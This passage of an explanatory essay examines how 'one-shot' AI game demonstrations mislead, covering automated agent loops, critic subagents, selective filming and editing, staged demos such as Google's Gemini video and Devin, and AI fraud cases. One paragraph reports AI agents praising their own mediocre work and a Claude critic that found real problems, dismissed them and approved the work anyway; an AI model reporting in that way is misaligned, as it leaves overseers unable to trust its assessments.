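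ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, named this one of its outstanding papers. Later work has found that the problem persists in a milder form. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team found an average loss of 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, though some lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) studied users who change their minds during a conversation and found losses of up to roughly 30%. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models can still do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. Their method based on this diagnosis recovered a significant part of the loss.

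These results don't transfer directly to making games. Kulkarni and the Dagstuhl group mostly tried out the model's answers and reported what went wrong, which the simulated user in the 2025 study never does. It only hands over requirements piece by piece. In the six-request track of *GameXpert-Bench*, the average score was 77 for the first request, 64 for the third and 82 for the sixth, so there was no steady decline. But the sixth request was always about sound, which the models handled well, and the track can't separate the effect of session length from the difficulty of the requests.

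If long sessions do vary more in quality than single prompts, makers also gain more by choosing among them. A hobbyist who abandons two hopelessly tangled sessions and posts the game made in the third is both steering the model and cherry-picking the result. Even if the hobbyist truthfully says that the game took twelve messages, that count leaves out the two failed sessions.

Makers also have a good reason to start again with a better prompt. After an evening of trial and error, the hobbyist knows that the board must turn sharply, the trees need shading and the left edge of the slope needs a wall. If she put all of this into one prompt and started a fresh session, the model would probably do better than it did in the earlier, messy one. The result would literally be one-shot, but the prompt would contain what she learned by playing the earlier versions, so a viewer who typed a first idea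 into the same model shouldn't expect as good a game.

### Steering as the normal way to work

Steering a model is a normal and sensible way to use it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, recommends starting most sessions by refining a plan with the model until it is solid. Claude can then usually finish the task in one pass, according to The Decoder. The people whose records Tencent's researchers studied also went on to ask for repairs and improvements. It makes sense to tell a model that the cursor doesn't work, unless the experiment is about what the model does alone.

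For someone who plans to steer a model herself, a steered demonstration is often more useful than an unsteered one. "Claude and I made this in two hours, with ten rounds of comments" would be an accurate and quite impressive caption for the Dagstuhl island game. Captions that credit the model alone or mention only the first prompt mislead people who want to leave a model to work unattended. They also mislead people comparing two models, because one may have had a much more patient tester.

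Reporting only the number of messages would be a crude correction, because "It shakes on the blocks" and a formula for where a brick should land each count as one message, though the formula requires much more of the person. Kulkarni's post prints the messages, so readers can tell them apart. It also credits a second person, Anton Baumann, with helping to test the game, and warns that known bugs remain.

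## What "one-shot" leaves out: automated loops, supplied material and familiar designs

A count of human messages also leaves out what the model does between them. In 2021 that was very little. When Chen and colleagues gave Codex one try at a HumanEval problem, the model wrote a short function and stopped. Popp's first attempt at her brick game in 2025 also consisted of one message and one response, but on a larger scale.

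By the summer of 2026, one message could start a day of work. The program that makes this possible can be shorter than ten lines, like the one printed in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. It starts a Claude session with a prompt from a file and, whenever a session ends, starts another with the same prompt. The loop has no stopping condition, but it stopped once when Claude accidentally killed the process running it.

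Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describes this way of working as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent". He quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying "I don't prompt Claude anymore", because Cherny has loops that do it for him. Osmani thinks this may be the future of working with coding agents, but he calls himself sceptical and warns readers to watch token costs.

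"One-shot" used to mean one message from the person and one response from the model, but now it limits only the person. The model can write a version, run it, look at screenshots, throw it away and start again a hundred times, and the maker can still truthfully write "one prompt" under the clip. Viewers who have the older meaning in mind will think the game came out right the first time.

The newer sense of "one-shot" is still informative. If nobody reported any bugs, the model must have found and repaired its own, an ability that separated strong models from weak ones in *GameXpert-Bench*. A good game from an unattended loop is evidence of this ability, which a single response cannot show, but it is poor evidence of what the same model will do for someone who types a sentence into a chat window and waits two minutes.

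### Claude of Duty

The best-known one-shot game of 2026 is Claude of Duty, a shooter that runs in a web browser. It was made by Matt Shumer, an AI investor. PC Gamer had criticized an earlier video of his that showed a nonexistent game. According to InternetUA's *Claude Opus 5 за одним запитом створив шутер* (2026), Shumer said in late July that Claude Opus 5 had written all of Claude of Duty from one text prompt. The code runs to about 55,000 lines. The program computes all the 3D models, textures and sounds when the page loads, so it uses no ready-made files for them. Players can sprint, jump, crouch, lean, aim and reload.

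Shumer then published the three-paragraph prompt, which 新智元 summarised. In the first paragraph, he asks for a shooter on the level of *Call of Duty*, with everything from the textures to the physics of "AAA" quality, the industry's label for its most expensive games. In the second, he tells the model to give each task to its own subagent (a further copy of the model with a narrower job) and to keep working in a loop. In the third, he makes another subagent the critic, which must send work back until the result amazes every agent involved. The prompt contains no software architecture, list of files or sequence of steps.

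Shumer calls the method the Gauntlet Loop. The main agent splits the job into pieces small enough to judge one at a time, and a subagent builds each piece. The critic compares the piece with a real game, identifies the biggest gap and sends the piece back. In *Opus 5游戏提示词爆火！24小时复刻3A巨作*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 鹭羽 (2026) quotes a passage of the prompt that requires a blind, side-by-side comparison, in which the critic must pick the better-looking picture without knowing which is which.

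A separate critic matters because agents overrate their own work. The Anthropic engineer who compared two set-ups for a retro game maker found that agents confidently praised what they had made even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Having another agent judge the work helped, but in early runs Claude, acting as the critic, found real problems, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer needed several rounds of checking its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and rewriting its instructions before its assessments were reasonable. Anyone who now types one sentence into that harness is also relying on the engineer's taste, which a count of messages would leave out. Shumer's prompt instead uses a famous game as the standard, which probably leaves the critic less room to be lenient.

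The same standard also means that the loop may never finish. 鹭羽 points out that Opus 5 can't yet match a real AAA game, so the user has to decide when to stop, and the target serves mainly to keep the model working. The user can also choose which version to keep. When the Anthropic engineer ran a similar loop for 5 to 15 rounds on each web page design, the later versions tended to be better, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle.

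The arithmetic of repeated tries also applies inside a single run. Suppose a game has 40 pieces, and a subagent's attempt at any piece meets the critic's standard one time in eight. If each piece gets only one attempt, the chance that all 40 are good enough is practically zero. If a loop retries each piece until it passes, each takes eight attempts on average and the whole game takes about 320, all in answer to one message. Real loops should need fewer, because each retry can use the critic's feedback. The maker can honestly report one run, and anyone with the same prompt and budget gets the same benefit, so "one-shot" misleads only people who take it to mean one attempt.

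### What the critic can see

An automated loop improves what its critic can check, which in these games has mostly been pictures. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave Opus 5 the opening paragraph of *The Lord of the Rings* and a budget of a million tokens, worth about $10, and asked for a 3D scene. After two hours, it had produced 5,500 lines of code and a world that ran. But according to 新智元, Karpathy cautioned that language models can't yet watch video natively or play a game themselves. Opus 5 had checked its progress through individual screenshots and had made several mistakes.

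A critic that sees only still pictures can more easily reject flat trees than a gun that fires a quarter of a second late. binRick's *Operation Blackout* (2026), another browser shooter built by parallel agents, is a clear example because its maker describes how far each part got. One of the project's programs takes screenshots under fixed conditions, and another measures twelve ways amateur graphics tend to differ from professional ones, such as flat untextured areas and jagged edges. The three graphics subsystems went through their full cycle of criticism, but the eight gameplay subsystems were still first drafts when the work stopped. Visitors can walk around a convincingly lit town, but "weapons, AI and audio are largely unverified in actual play".

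Even the picture critic needed supervision. Five scenes failed the colour test at once because the test wrongly scored muted frames with deep shadows as garish. binRick also warns that the frames don't yet look like *Call of Duty*, and that passing all the checks means only that no known fault is present.

Critics can also use the program, as the one in Anthropic's harness did. In a later version of that harness, a one-line request for a music production program led to about four hours of work costing $124. The critic reported that the program looked impressive, but that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Judging the screen alone would not have revealed the button's fault. The builder then got another attempt.

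### The reruns

Publishing the prompt let other people try the same thing, and many did. The $423 game and the $863 bicycle race mentioned earlier were among the results, and the race used 1.2 billion tokens. Another maker left Opus 5 running for a full day on a game modelled on *Fallout*. The game is a single 2.3-megabyte file with a map to explore, characters with branching conversations and a working version of the series' wrist computer. 鹭羽 lists a "Claudepunk 2077" and a kart racer that anyone can play in a browser. 鹭羽 also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same instructions, produced results only slightly worse than Opus 5's.

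These reruns are good evidence that Shumer's result wasn't a fluke and didn't depend on one model. They don't give a success rate, because nobody counted the people who tried the prompt and got nothing worth showing.

Some also involved more human work than the name of the method suggests. 鹭羽's headline example is *The Long Silence*, a space exploration game that a user called Anshu made in 24 hours. Anshu first asked for a game in which the player could walk around and fly a ship, with graphics that didn't look like plastic and a steady 60 frames per second. Anshu left the story and the architecture to Opus 5, which also had access to the 3D modelling program Blender. Once a playible version existed, Anshu told the model to improve the visuals for 24 hours without a break, forbade it to lower its standards, and encouraged it. During the day Anshu checked progress on a phone and told the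 model to change priorities when it spent too long on planets. Afterwards, other Claude sessions repaired the rendering, cleaned up the code and put the game online.

This is multi-turn prompting in which one turn lasted a day. 鹭羽 describes the stages openly, so readers can see that. A short clip captioned "24 hours, one person, Opus 5" would also be accurate, but viewers wouldn't know that anyone had steered the model.

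### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used his short loop to have 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the C language from scratch, a much harder job than writing a game. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. In that time the copies read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It can build working versions of the game *Doom* and, for three kinds of processor, the Linux operating system's kernel.

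The agents worked unattended, but Carlini writes that most of his effort "went into designing the environment around Claude". He collected test suites, wrote programs to check the compiler's output, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he built a system that blocked such changes.

Carlini's biggest intervention came when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Until then, each had worked on a different failing test. The kernel was one enormous task, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini wrote a test program that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, the standard free C compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in the files Claude's compiler had handled. Each agent had a different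 set of those files, so each could work on a different bug.

This amounts to steering, since Carlini noticed that the models were stuck, worked out why, and changed the tests so that they could continue. Because he did this through the tests, someone counting his messages to the model would find almost no steering. The games of that summer needed less of it because their makers could stop whenever the picture looked good. A compiler has to be correct, and Carlini warns that an agent working towards a faulty test will solve the wrong problem.

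Carlini is just as specific about what the compiler can't do. It calls GCC to generate the 16-bit code that an ordinary PC needs to start booting Linux, because Claude's version came to more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The team's own assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a program, were still buggy, so he used GCC's for the demonstration video. The programs the compiler produces are slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. He tried hard to remove several of these limits and mostly failed.

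All of this would fit under the true caption "Claude built a C compiler that compiles Linux". Listing the exceptions makes the demonstration more convincing, because a reader can see exactly where the model's work ends and GCC's begins. Carlini had also given the same project to earlier models in the series. Most of the earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project. Opus 4.6's success is therefore one result in a known sequence. Carlini chose the task to find out what models could "just barely achieve".

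### What the model had to start with

The label "one-shot" leaves out the machine's work in automated loops and the work that people, or other machines, did on supplied material before the first message. Toumbourou's beat 'em up for his nephew Aiden, which he says Claude Fable 5.2 one-shotted in November 2026, used several kinds of such material.

The design was the largest piece of supplied material. Aiden had drawn heroes based on the family, with powers suited to their interests, and had an outline of a story in which the players rescue a puppy and can unlock Mum and Dad. Toumbourou had made the earlier version in June with two older Claude models and a template for side-scrolling games, but he didn't think it was worth playing for more than a couple of minutes. The image and sound generators came from OpenAI and ElevenLabs, and the prompt also let the model use anything it found online.

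How much each of these contributed is partly guesswork. The June code probably mattered little, since the model replaced most of it. The drawings mattered a great deal, because they settled who was in the game and what they looked like. The outside services also mattered, since the model produced roughly 175 images and 140 audio clips during the night. Without an image generator, it would have had to draw every villain in code, as Opus 5 did with the walls and guns in Claude of Duty. The finished game is therefore a demonstration of Fable 5.2 working with two other products. Willison used the same arrangement for a game about a raccoon heist. He gave Claude an OpenAI key so that it could make textures, and told it to work without asking him for further design decisions. He found the key worked very well for filling gaps in Claude's abilities.

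The night's work was still impressive. Without being asked, the model added cutscenes, crates to smash and an ending. It also wrote a bot that played through all twelve stages and checked the screenshots for problems, which covered some of the testing that Kulkarni had to do by hand in 2025. When Aiden saw the game, he said it was exactly as he had imagined. The family still requested changes later. These turned his brother's character into the Hulk, made Aiden's own weapon a blast across the whole screen, and added several relatives, each based on a few photographs and a special move that Aiden had picked.

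The June version is more useful as a comparison than as source material. The same uncle tried to make the same child's game twice, five months apart. The first attempt bored everyone, while the second kept a family busy for an afternoon and an evening. The comparison isn't clean, because the prompt, the tools and probably the effort differed, but it still shows more about how models improved than a clip of the November game alone could.

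### When the name does the designing

A prompt that names something famous can also draw on material the maker never supplies. Hanselman (2026), in *The danger of glamourizing one shots*, proposes a test for anyone impressed by a model that made Minecraft in one go: "Ask them to one shot Minecraft without using the word Minecraft." Hanselman, a programmer at Microsoft, argues that the word supplies most of the specification. It stands for cubes, digging, crafting, monsters at night and hundreds of smaller decisions that other people made and millions have since written about. He expects a model given only the name to return the most average version of the game. He does not report trying the test.

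In a video called "Stop Being Tricked", summarized in *Demo porn*, the programmer and streamer ThePrimeagen argues that results are easier to like when the prompt specifies very little. Someone who asks an image generator for a crab, with no particular crab in mind, will be happy with nearly any result. Nearly all of those results would be wrong for someone who wanted one crab at one angle in one light. He says the same applies to one-shot games, because a person who hasn't decided what the game should be like can't be disappointed by it.

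The same model can look nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on how much the person asking cares about the details. Suppose a one-line request for a snowboarding game leaves ten design choices open, such as whether the camera sits behind the rider or to the side and whether a crash ends the run, and each has two equally likely answers. Someone with no preferences is happy with every result, while someone with firm views on all ten gets the game she wants one time in 1,024. If she specifies six of the choices in her prompt and the model follows them, her chance improves to one in 16. Naming a famous game would settle all ten, because its design is already familiar to her and covered by the model's training.

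ThePrimeagen tried it with a golf game. Within minutes, Opus 5 produced a stick figure swinging a club, but the swing looked odd and the figure faced the ball the wrong way. He spent two hours asking for corrections, which cost $117 and used 72 million tokens, and estimated that he had about a quarter of what he had envisioned. This is one attempt, assessed by someone arguing a position, and it seems a hard case for a model that has to judge movement from still images. He accepts the demonstrations as a real milestone and objects only to the idea that they show people getting the specific game they want.

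The third worry is that models do well at shooters and platform games because their training data is full of them. Axios made a strong version of this claim, reporting that current models can only remake games that already exist. But a model can make a familiar kind of game without copying one. *Call of Duty* was never a browser game written in JavaScript, so the model had to work out most of the code for Claude of Duty without copying it, presumably with help from the many tutorials and small open projects on similar games. Familiarity does affect how well a success predicts performance on a game whose rules nobody has written down before.

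In late October Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code not to recreate a specific existing game, "even if it is renamed or called original", as Parker (2026) reported in *Claude Can No Longer Produce A 'Recreation' Of Existing Games*. That headline overstates the change a little. Kicevski (2026), in *Anthropic Adds a Claude Code Rule Against Recreating Existing Games*, describes the rule as an instruction to the model, and models don't always follow instructions. The rule pushes makers towards something like Hanselman's test. It may also make familiar designs harder to spot, because a maker who carefully describes cubes, pickaxes and green exploding monsters gets much the same help from the training data as one who types the game's title.

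### Replies from particular cases

Several of the year's projects count against one or more of these arguments.

The C compiler is the strongest evidence against the point about vague prompts, because the C language has an exact definition and thousands of tests check whether a compiler follows it. A compiler that looks plausible but compiles programs incorrectly fails those tests. Carlini also cut the agents off from the internet during the work, but this is only weak evidence against the point about training data, since compilers are among the most thoroughly documented programs and Claude's training data almost certainly covered many of them.

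*Shepherd's Dog* (van Gilst, 2026) offers a better reply on originality. Van Gilst had had a game in mind for years and used the idea as a private test of new models. In June he gave it to Anthropic's latest model, which reasoned for a long time, worked for 45 minutes, used more than €20 of tokens and returned a single file of 2,319 lines. He called the game "really fun and exactly how I imagined it", and wrote that no earlier model had managed this for him in one go. He links to the game, which readers can play, and to the earlier models' attempts.

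This is nearly the opposite of the golf game, because Van Gilst had a specific idea, sent one message and was satisfied with the result. But only he can judge whether the result matched what he had imagined, and he may well have learned how to describe the idea by putting it to a series of models. Herding sheep is also fairly simple to simulate. Still, the claim that models can only remake existing games was already too strong before Axios published it.

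Aiden's game falls somewhere between the two. The genre is familiar, and the prompt names the *Ninja Turtles* games and *Streets of Rage* as references for how it should feel, but the heroes, villains and plot are original. People probably often want this mixture from these tools. It suggests an easier version of Hanselman's challenge, which would keep a familiar genre but change it in a way that can't be in the model's training data, such as a snowboarding game in which the rider has to get back up the mountain.

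### A ledger of effort

"One-shot" gives only the number of prompts, usually one. A fuller account would list what went into the run, as the table does for the compiler and for the first night of Aiden's game.

| Entry | C compiler | Aiden's game, first night |
|---|---|---|
| Human messages | Standing prompts, reused automatically; the person revised the tests throughout | One |
| Model calls | Nearly 2,000 sessions, each with its own calls | – |
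| Tokens | 2 billion read, 140 million written | – |
| Money | Just under $20,000 | – |
| Time | Two weeks | One night |
| Supplied material | Test suites, checking programs, GCC for comparison | Scanned drawings, the June version, image and sound services |
| Named models to copy | GCC | *Ninja Turtles* games, *Streets of Rage* |

The dashes mark figures that Toumbourou's account of the night doesn't include. Carlini's total is for sessions, not calls, and the two numbers can differ greatly, since automated runs in *3D GameDev Arena* averaged about a thousand calls each.

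Tokens and money need separate rows because token counts don't convert reliably into dollars. The $423 game cost about 61 cents per million tokens, the bicycle race 72 cents, the golf game $1.63 and the compiler more than $9. Providers charge more for text that a model writes than for text it reads, and much less for text it rereads, and people probably differ in which of these they count. TecStudio's *Claude Fable 5.2 cria shooter inspirado em Gears of War* (2026) reported that making a playable shooter from a three-line prompt used 8.63 billion tokens. That would cost about $6,200 at the bicycle race's rate and about $80,000 at the compiler's.

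Estimates based on the finished code are even worse. An automatic tool estimated that regenerating *Operation Blackout* would cost $27 in tokens, compared with $2.46 million for human developers. The $27 presumably covers writing the final 48,000 lines once, without failed drafts, screenshots or a critic, and nobody made these games that way.

Human work is harder to record in the ledger. Carlini doesn't give the hours he spent on tests, and nobody timed Aiden's drawing. The ledger also covers only one run, so the number of discarded runs has to be reported with it. For the hobbyist's snowboarding clip, a caption could list everything: three messages, a ready-made rider and music track, no named game, and five other attempts thrown away.

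## How recording and editing hide defects

Even viewers who read such a full caption would not learn that the rider falls through the snow near the left edge of the slope. The hobbyist found this fault while testing, so she kept to the middle when she recorded. A clip shows one route through a program, and the person who chose it usually knows where the program breaks.

### The chosen route

Suppose the snowboarding game has 20 features, such as turning, jumping and keeping score, and six of them are broken. A stranger tries five at random. Of the 15,504 possible sets of five, 2,002 contain only working features, so the stranger finds no defects about 13% of the time. The hobbyist knows which features work, so she can always film five that do. She could also film all 14 working features, which a stranger picking 14 at random would choose on average once in 38,760 attempts.

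A faultless trial by the stranger is useful evidence, because it is nearly eight times as likely if nothing is broken as if six features are. When someone who knows the game records the clip, a faultless result is equally likely in both cases, so viewers learn nothing about the features she left out.

Players use some features of a game more than others. Everyone who opens the game will turn and jump within a minute, but few will touch the settings menu, so one steering fault matters more than several menu faults. A maker who has hardly tested the game can't deliberately avoid its faults while recording, so the resulting clip may be more representative.

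Choosing when to start and stop the clip also helps hide defects. Suppose glitches appear at random, once every ten seconds on average. A randomly chosen 25-second stretch has about an 8% chance of containing no glitches, but the hobbyist's four minutes of footage has about a 91% chance of containing at least one such stretch. She could probably get a clean clip from a very bad game without trying to avoid glitches while playing.

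### What viewers can't see

Some faults stay hidden on any route because the viewer isn't holding the controls. One is input delay, the time between pressing a key and seeing the result. If the board turns a fifth of a second late, a player feels it at once, but a viewer can't tell without seeing the key press. A practised presenter can also hide the delay by pressing early. Control feel is just as hard to judge, because whether the board turns too sharply depends on where the player wanted to go, which the video doesn't show.

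Other faults could appear on video but rarely appear in a short clip. After a crash, the restart button may do nothing. The finish line may not end the race, so nobody can win. A saved game may fail to load the next day. The game may become very slow after 20 minutes because it never deletes the trees the rider has passed. It may also run well on the hobbyist's computer but badly on a phone, which has a slower chip and no keyboard.

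Footage is more useful for finding defects when nobody has selected it to make the game look good. The AI judge in *SWE-Game* found most defects from video, but a judge shown only the middle of the slope could not have done so.

### What editing can add

Cuts let a maker combine the best moments from several recordings, or even from several versions of a game. If the trees looked right in Tuesday's version and the jumps worked in Wednesday's, one clip can show both, although no single version had both.

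Speeding up a recording can hide how slowly the software runs. A game that runs at only 15 frames a second looks jerky. If the maker runs the game's clock at a quarter of its normal speed and plays the recording back four times faster, viewers see a smooth 60 frames a second. Speeding up a clip of an AI model at work also hides how long the work took.

A music track can hide missing or late sound effects. The maker can also set up the game's state before recording, for example by using a developer command to start on level four with a high score. Viewers will assume somebody played through the first three levels, which may be impossible to finish.

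Trailers for ordinary games use most of these techniques, and few people mind, because they know a trailer is an advertisement. The techniques mislead more when the maker offers the footage as evidence of what a model can do. Three cases from 2023 and 2024 show this happening with earlier models.

### The Gemini video, 2023

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video called "Hands on with Gemini". In the video, a person draws, does tricks and talks aloud to an AI that seems to watch through a camera and answer immediately. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Google had given Gemini still frames and typed text, rather than voice or video.

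Much of the evidence came from Google. On the day of the launch, Google creative director Chen (2023) published many of the prompts in *How it's Made*, a post for developers. They gave Gemini more help than the video suggested. Given only a picture of a fist, Gemini described someone knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors after Chen showed it three hand positions together and added, "Hint: it's a game."

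For a trick with a ball under one of three cups, the prompt contained descriptions of two swaps, the ball's position after each, and a question about a third swap. Chen wrote that Gemini didn't always answer correctly, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes led to errors. In another scene, the person asks for a game idea based on a map, and Gemini seems to invent a game of guessing countries. The BBC pointed out that in Google's written account, a person had supplied the rules and examples of a right and a wrong guess.

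Google disclosed in the video's YouTube description, which Gizmodo quoted, that "latency has been reduced" and that Gemini's answers were shortened. The description didn't mention the still images and typed prompts, which mattered more. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a conference that the video was "completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). She meant that the prompts and responses were real, which may well be true, but the main complaint was that viewers had been led to imagine different prompts. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the Gemini project, posted a second video of the real process. According to Android Authority, Gemini received a still image with text and took four or five seconds to answer.

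The National Advertising Division, which monitors US advertising for the non-profit BBB National Programs, later opened an inquiry. BBB National Programs announced in *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) that Google had agreed to remove the standalone video from search results. The video remained viewable alongside the post explaining how Google made it. The division did not rule on whether the video was misleading.

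About a year after the original video, people could have this kind of conversation with Gemini 2.0. The Decoder described a one-minute phone video in which Willison talked to it live about objects in front of the camera. Google DeepMind's page *Project Astra*, about a research assistant that can see and talk, states that each demonstration was filmed in real time and in one continuous take. This rules out cuts and speed changes, though Google could still have chosen the best take. In March 2026, Google offered developers a model for live voice and vision, described in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026), and it has since released newer live models. The 2023 video was therefore a reasonable forecast, but it misled people about the model Google was launching.

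### Devin's freelance job, 2024

In March 2024 the startup Cognition presented Devin as the "first AI software engineer". Its video "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle" was named after a website where people hire freelancers. According to *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, the video showed Devin installing and running a machine-learning project for an Upwork customer without human help. Cognition said viewers could watch Devin get paid for doing work.

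Carl Brown, a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the customer's request. He concluded that Devin had not done the job the customer advertised and had spent time fixing errors in its own code. A viewer who sees an agent fix bugs can easily assume that they were in the customer's code.

Brown also looked at the timestamps visible in Devin's chat window, which ran over many hours and into the next day. The video made the work look quick because the editing had removed the waiting. Brown did the requested task himself in about half an hour.

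Futurism's *Blame Devin* quotes Brown calling Devin's work "kind of impressive" and the claim about paid work "just a lie". Both judgments are reasonable, because running somebody else's machine-learning code was an achievement for an agent in early 2024, but the video didn't show what Cognition said it showed.

To its credit, Cognition had also reported that Devin could resolve only 13.86% of a set of real problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which meant it failed on about 86%. The research group Answer.AI later spent a month testing Devin on more than 20 tasks of its own. TweakTown reported the result under the headline *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*. The tasks were different, so the close match may be a coincidence, but Cognition's percentage was a better guide to this result than its video.

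Coding agents have improved greatly since then. In 2026, Carlini's agents wrote a C compiler, a far harder task than the one Devin failed.

### *Air Head*, 2024

OpenAI announced Sora, a model that makes video from text, in February 2024. In March, the company's post *Sora* (2024) presented work by artists who had early access. One film, *Air Head*, follows a man with a yellow balloon for a head. Shy Kids, a Toronto production company, made it with a team of three.

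Patrick Cederberg, who handled the post-production, described the process in an interview for fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024). The balloon was not always yellow and sometimes had a face, and Sora often added a string hanging down the front of the man's shirt. The team had to recolour the balloon and remove the faces and strings. Many clips came out in unrequested slow motion, so the team sped them up. Sora would not generate a shot that moved up from the man's jeans to the balloon, so the team generated a tall picture and moved a cropped frame up it.

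The team then adjusted the colours, added film grain and used another company's AI tool to increase the resolution. The music was an old Shy Kids song, and Cederberg provided the character's voice.

Most of Sora's footage never appeared in the film. Cederberg guessed that the team generated 300 times as much as it used, though he warned that his maths was bad. The film uses about 90 seconds of footage, so a 300-to-one ratio would require seven and a half hours of material, or at least 1,350 clips of up to 20 seconds. At 10 to 20 minutes per clip, rendering them would take at least 225 hours, and the film took two weeks at most. He also said the team made "hundreds" of clips lasting 10 to 20 seconds each, which implies a ratio of roughly 20 to 200 to one. Even at the low end, the team discarded about 95% of what Sora produced.

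Futurism criticised OpenAI for presenting the film without a disclaimer about the extra editing. OpenAI now states in its post that the artists edited the videos and were free to modify what Sora generated. Either OpenAI added this later or Futurism overlooked it.

Shy Kids was open about how it made the film. It released a behind-the-scenes video in which the director, Walter Woodman, called Sora "very much a slot machine", as DIYPhotography's *Sora AI isn't a 'magic trick' says Shy Kids' Air Head* reported. *Air Head* is good evidence of what three skilled filmmakers could do with Sora in two weeks, but poor evidence of what someone would get by typing a description of a man with a balloon for a head. Later models automated some of the manual work. OpenAI's Sora 2, released in 2025, could generate speech and sound effects along with the picture.

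### Two games on one screen

In late September 2026, a new kind of clip spread on X. One post said that "AI hackers" had put skateboarding into *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. Other clips seemed to show *Minecraft* characters in *Elden Ring*, Super Mario in *Dark Souls*, and Spider-Man in a Batman game.

According to VGC's *AI game mashup videos on social media spark debate and backlash* (2026), the makers of these videos reportedly use Claude Opus 5.5 to decompile two games, turning the finished programs back into code that people can read and change. They run both games at once and lay parts of one picture over the other, much as a television studio puts a presenter in front of a weather map, so the characters from the first game are never inside the second.

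The software also links actions in the two games. When the player fires a bow in *Minecraft*, a bow also fires in *Elden Ring*, so the *Minecraft* character seems to have shot the arrow. Synchronizing two commercial games is a technical feat, but a smaller one than the captions imply. If the character were really in *Elden Ring*, walls would block it and enemies would attack it. With an overlay, the enemies presumably react to *Elden Ring*'s own hero underneath. A short clip can leave out the moments when the two pictures don't match, such as when one character stops at a wall and the other keeps walking.

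Some of the strongest complaints came from modders, the hobbyists who alter existing games. One of them, Kran, uses AI for modding and sees a lot of potential in it, but said there was "nothing creative" about the mashups. Others warned that AI tools can take shortcuts that cause trouble later, and that people who rely on them may not understand the code they publish. These complaints are not about whether the clips are accurate. To find out how far the two games in a mashup interact, someone would have to play it and try to break it.

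### When staging becomes fraud

Misleading footage is not automatically fraud. Under U.S. securities law, a person commits fraud by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement about something important to investors. Omitting a fact can also be fraud if it makes other statements misleading. The hobbyist sells nothing, so her caption "from one prompt" is at worst a minor lie. The same caption in a pitch to investors in her game studio could have legal consequences.

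The start-up Nikola released a video of a prototype truck that seemed to be driving along a road. *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of technology fraud cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, recounts that, according to the regulator, the truck was rolling downhill. Nikola paid $125 million to settle claims that it had misled investors, without admitting or denying them.

The leading AI case concerns Nate, an app that was supposed to let users buy from any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed the purchases. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the office alleges that the app's actual automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines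 placed the orders by hand.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment markets, sued him at the same time. According to its complaint, SEC (2025), Saniger staged the demonstrations by requiring engineers to stand by while potential investors tried the app, so that every test purchase would succeed. He also allegedly gave the engineers a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses, so that workers could quickly complete their later orders.

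One investor's employee made a purchase with the app, which appeared to work, and later asked how often a human had to get involved. Saniger replied that success rates were 93% to 97%, and above 99% for the most important shops. The SEC alleges that workers were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. Nate raised more than $42 million, and its investors lost nearly all of it.

If the allegations are true, a live, unedited trial deceived the employee. This worked because shoppers expect to wait a little for an order to go through, which gives a person time to step in. Nobody could secretly stand in for a browser game this way, since the picture has to change within a fraction of a second of each key press.

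The Gemini video differs from the alleged conduct at Nate because Gemini did produce the answers, although from easier prompts than viewers assumed, and Google published its method the same day. Prosecutors say that Nate's AI did almost none of the work and that Saniger hid this from investors and most of his staff.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Both cases were still at an early stage in June 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. He was free on a $250,000 bond, and the criminal court had set a status conference for 5 November. The firm describes the case as the first over AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement, so it may give companies their first clear ruling on how far they can exaggerate.

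## Which results get posted, published and shared

The public can get a false picture of a model even if nobody stages or edits a clip and every caption is true. The hobbyist's cousin made one run of a snowboarding game, got a black screen and posted nothing. That was sensible, because few people want to look at a black screen. But if thousands of people do the same, someone who sees only the successes will think the model is much better than it is.

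### The file drawer

Studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that find nothing, which scientists call publication bias. Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, named it after the file drawers where researchers leave unpublished studies.

Rosenthal described an extreme case in which a whole field studies effects that don't exist and journals publish only the statistically significant results. Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time, so about 5% of the field's studies would still qualify. Every published finding would be false, and the other 95% of studies would sit in file drawers. A hundred published findings could then come from 2,000 studies.

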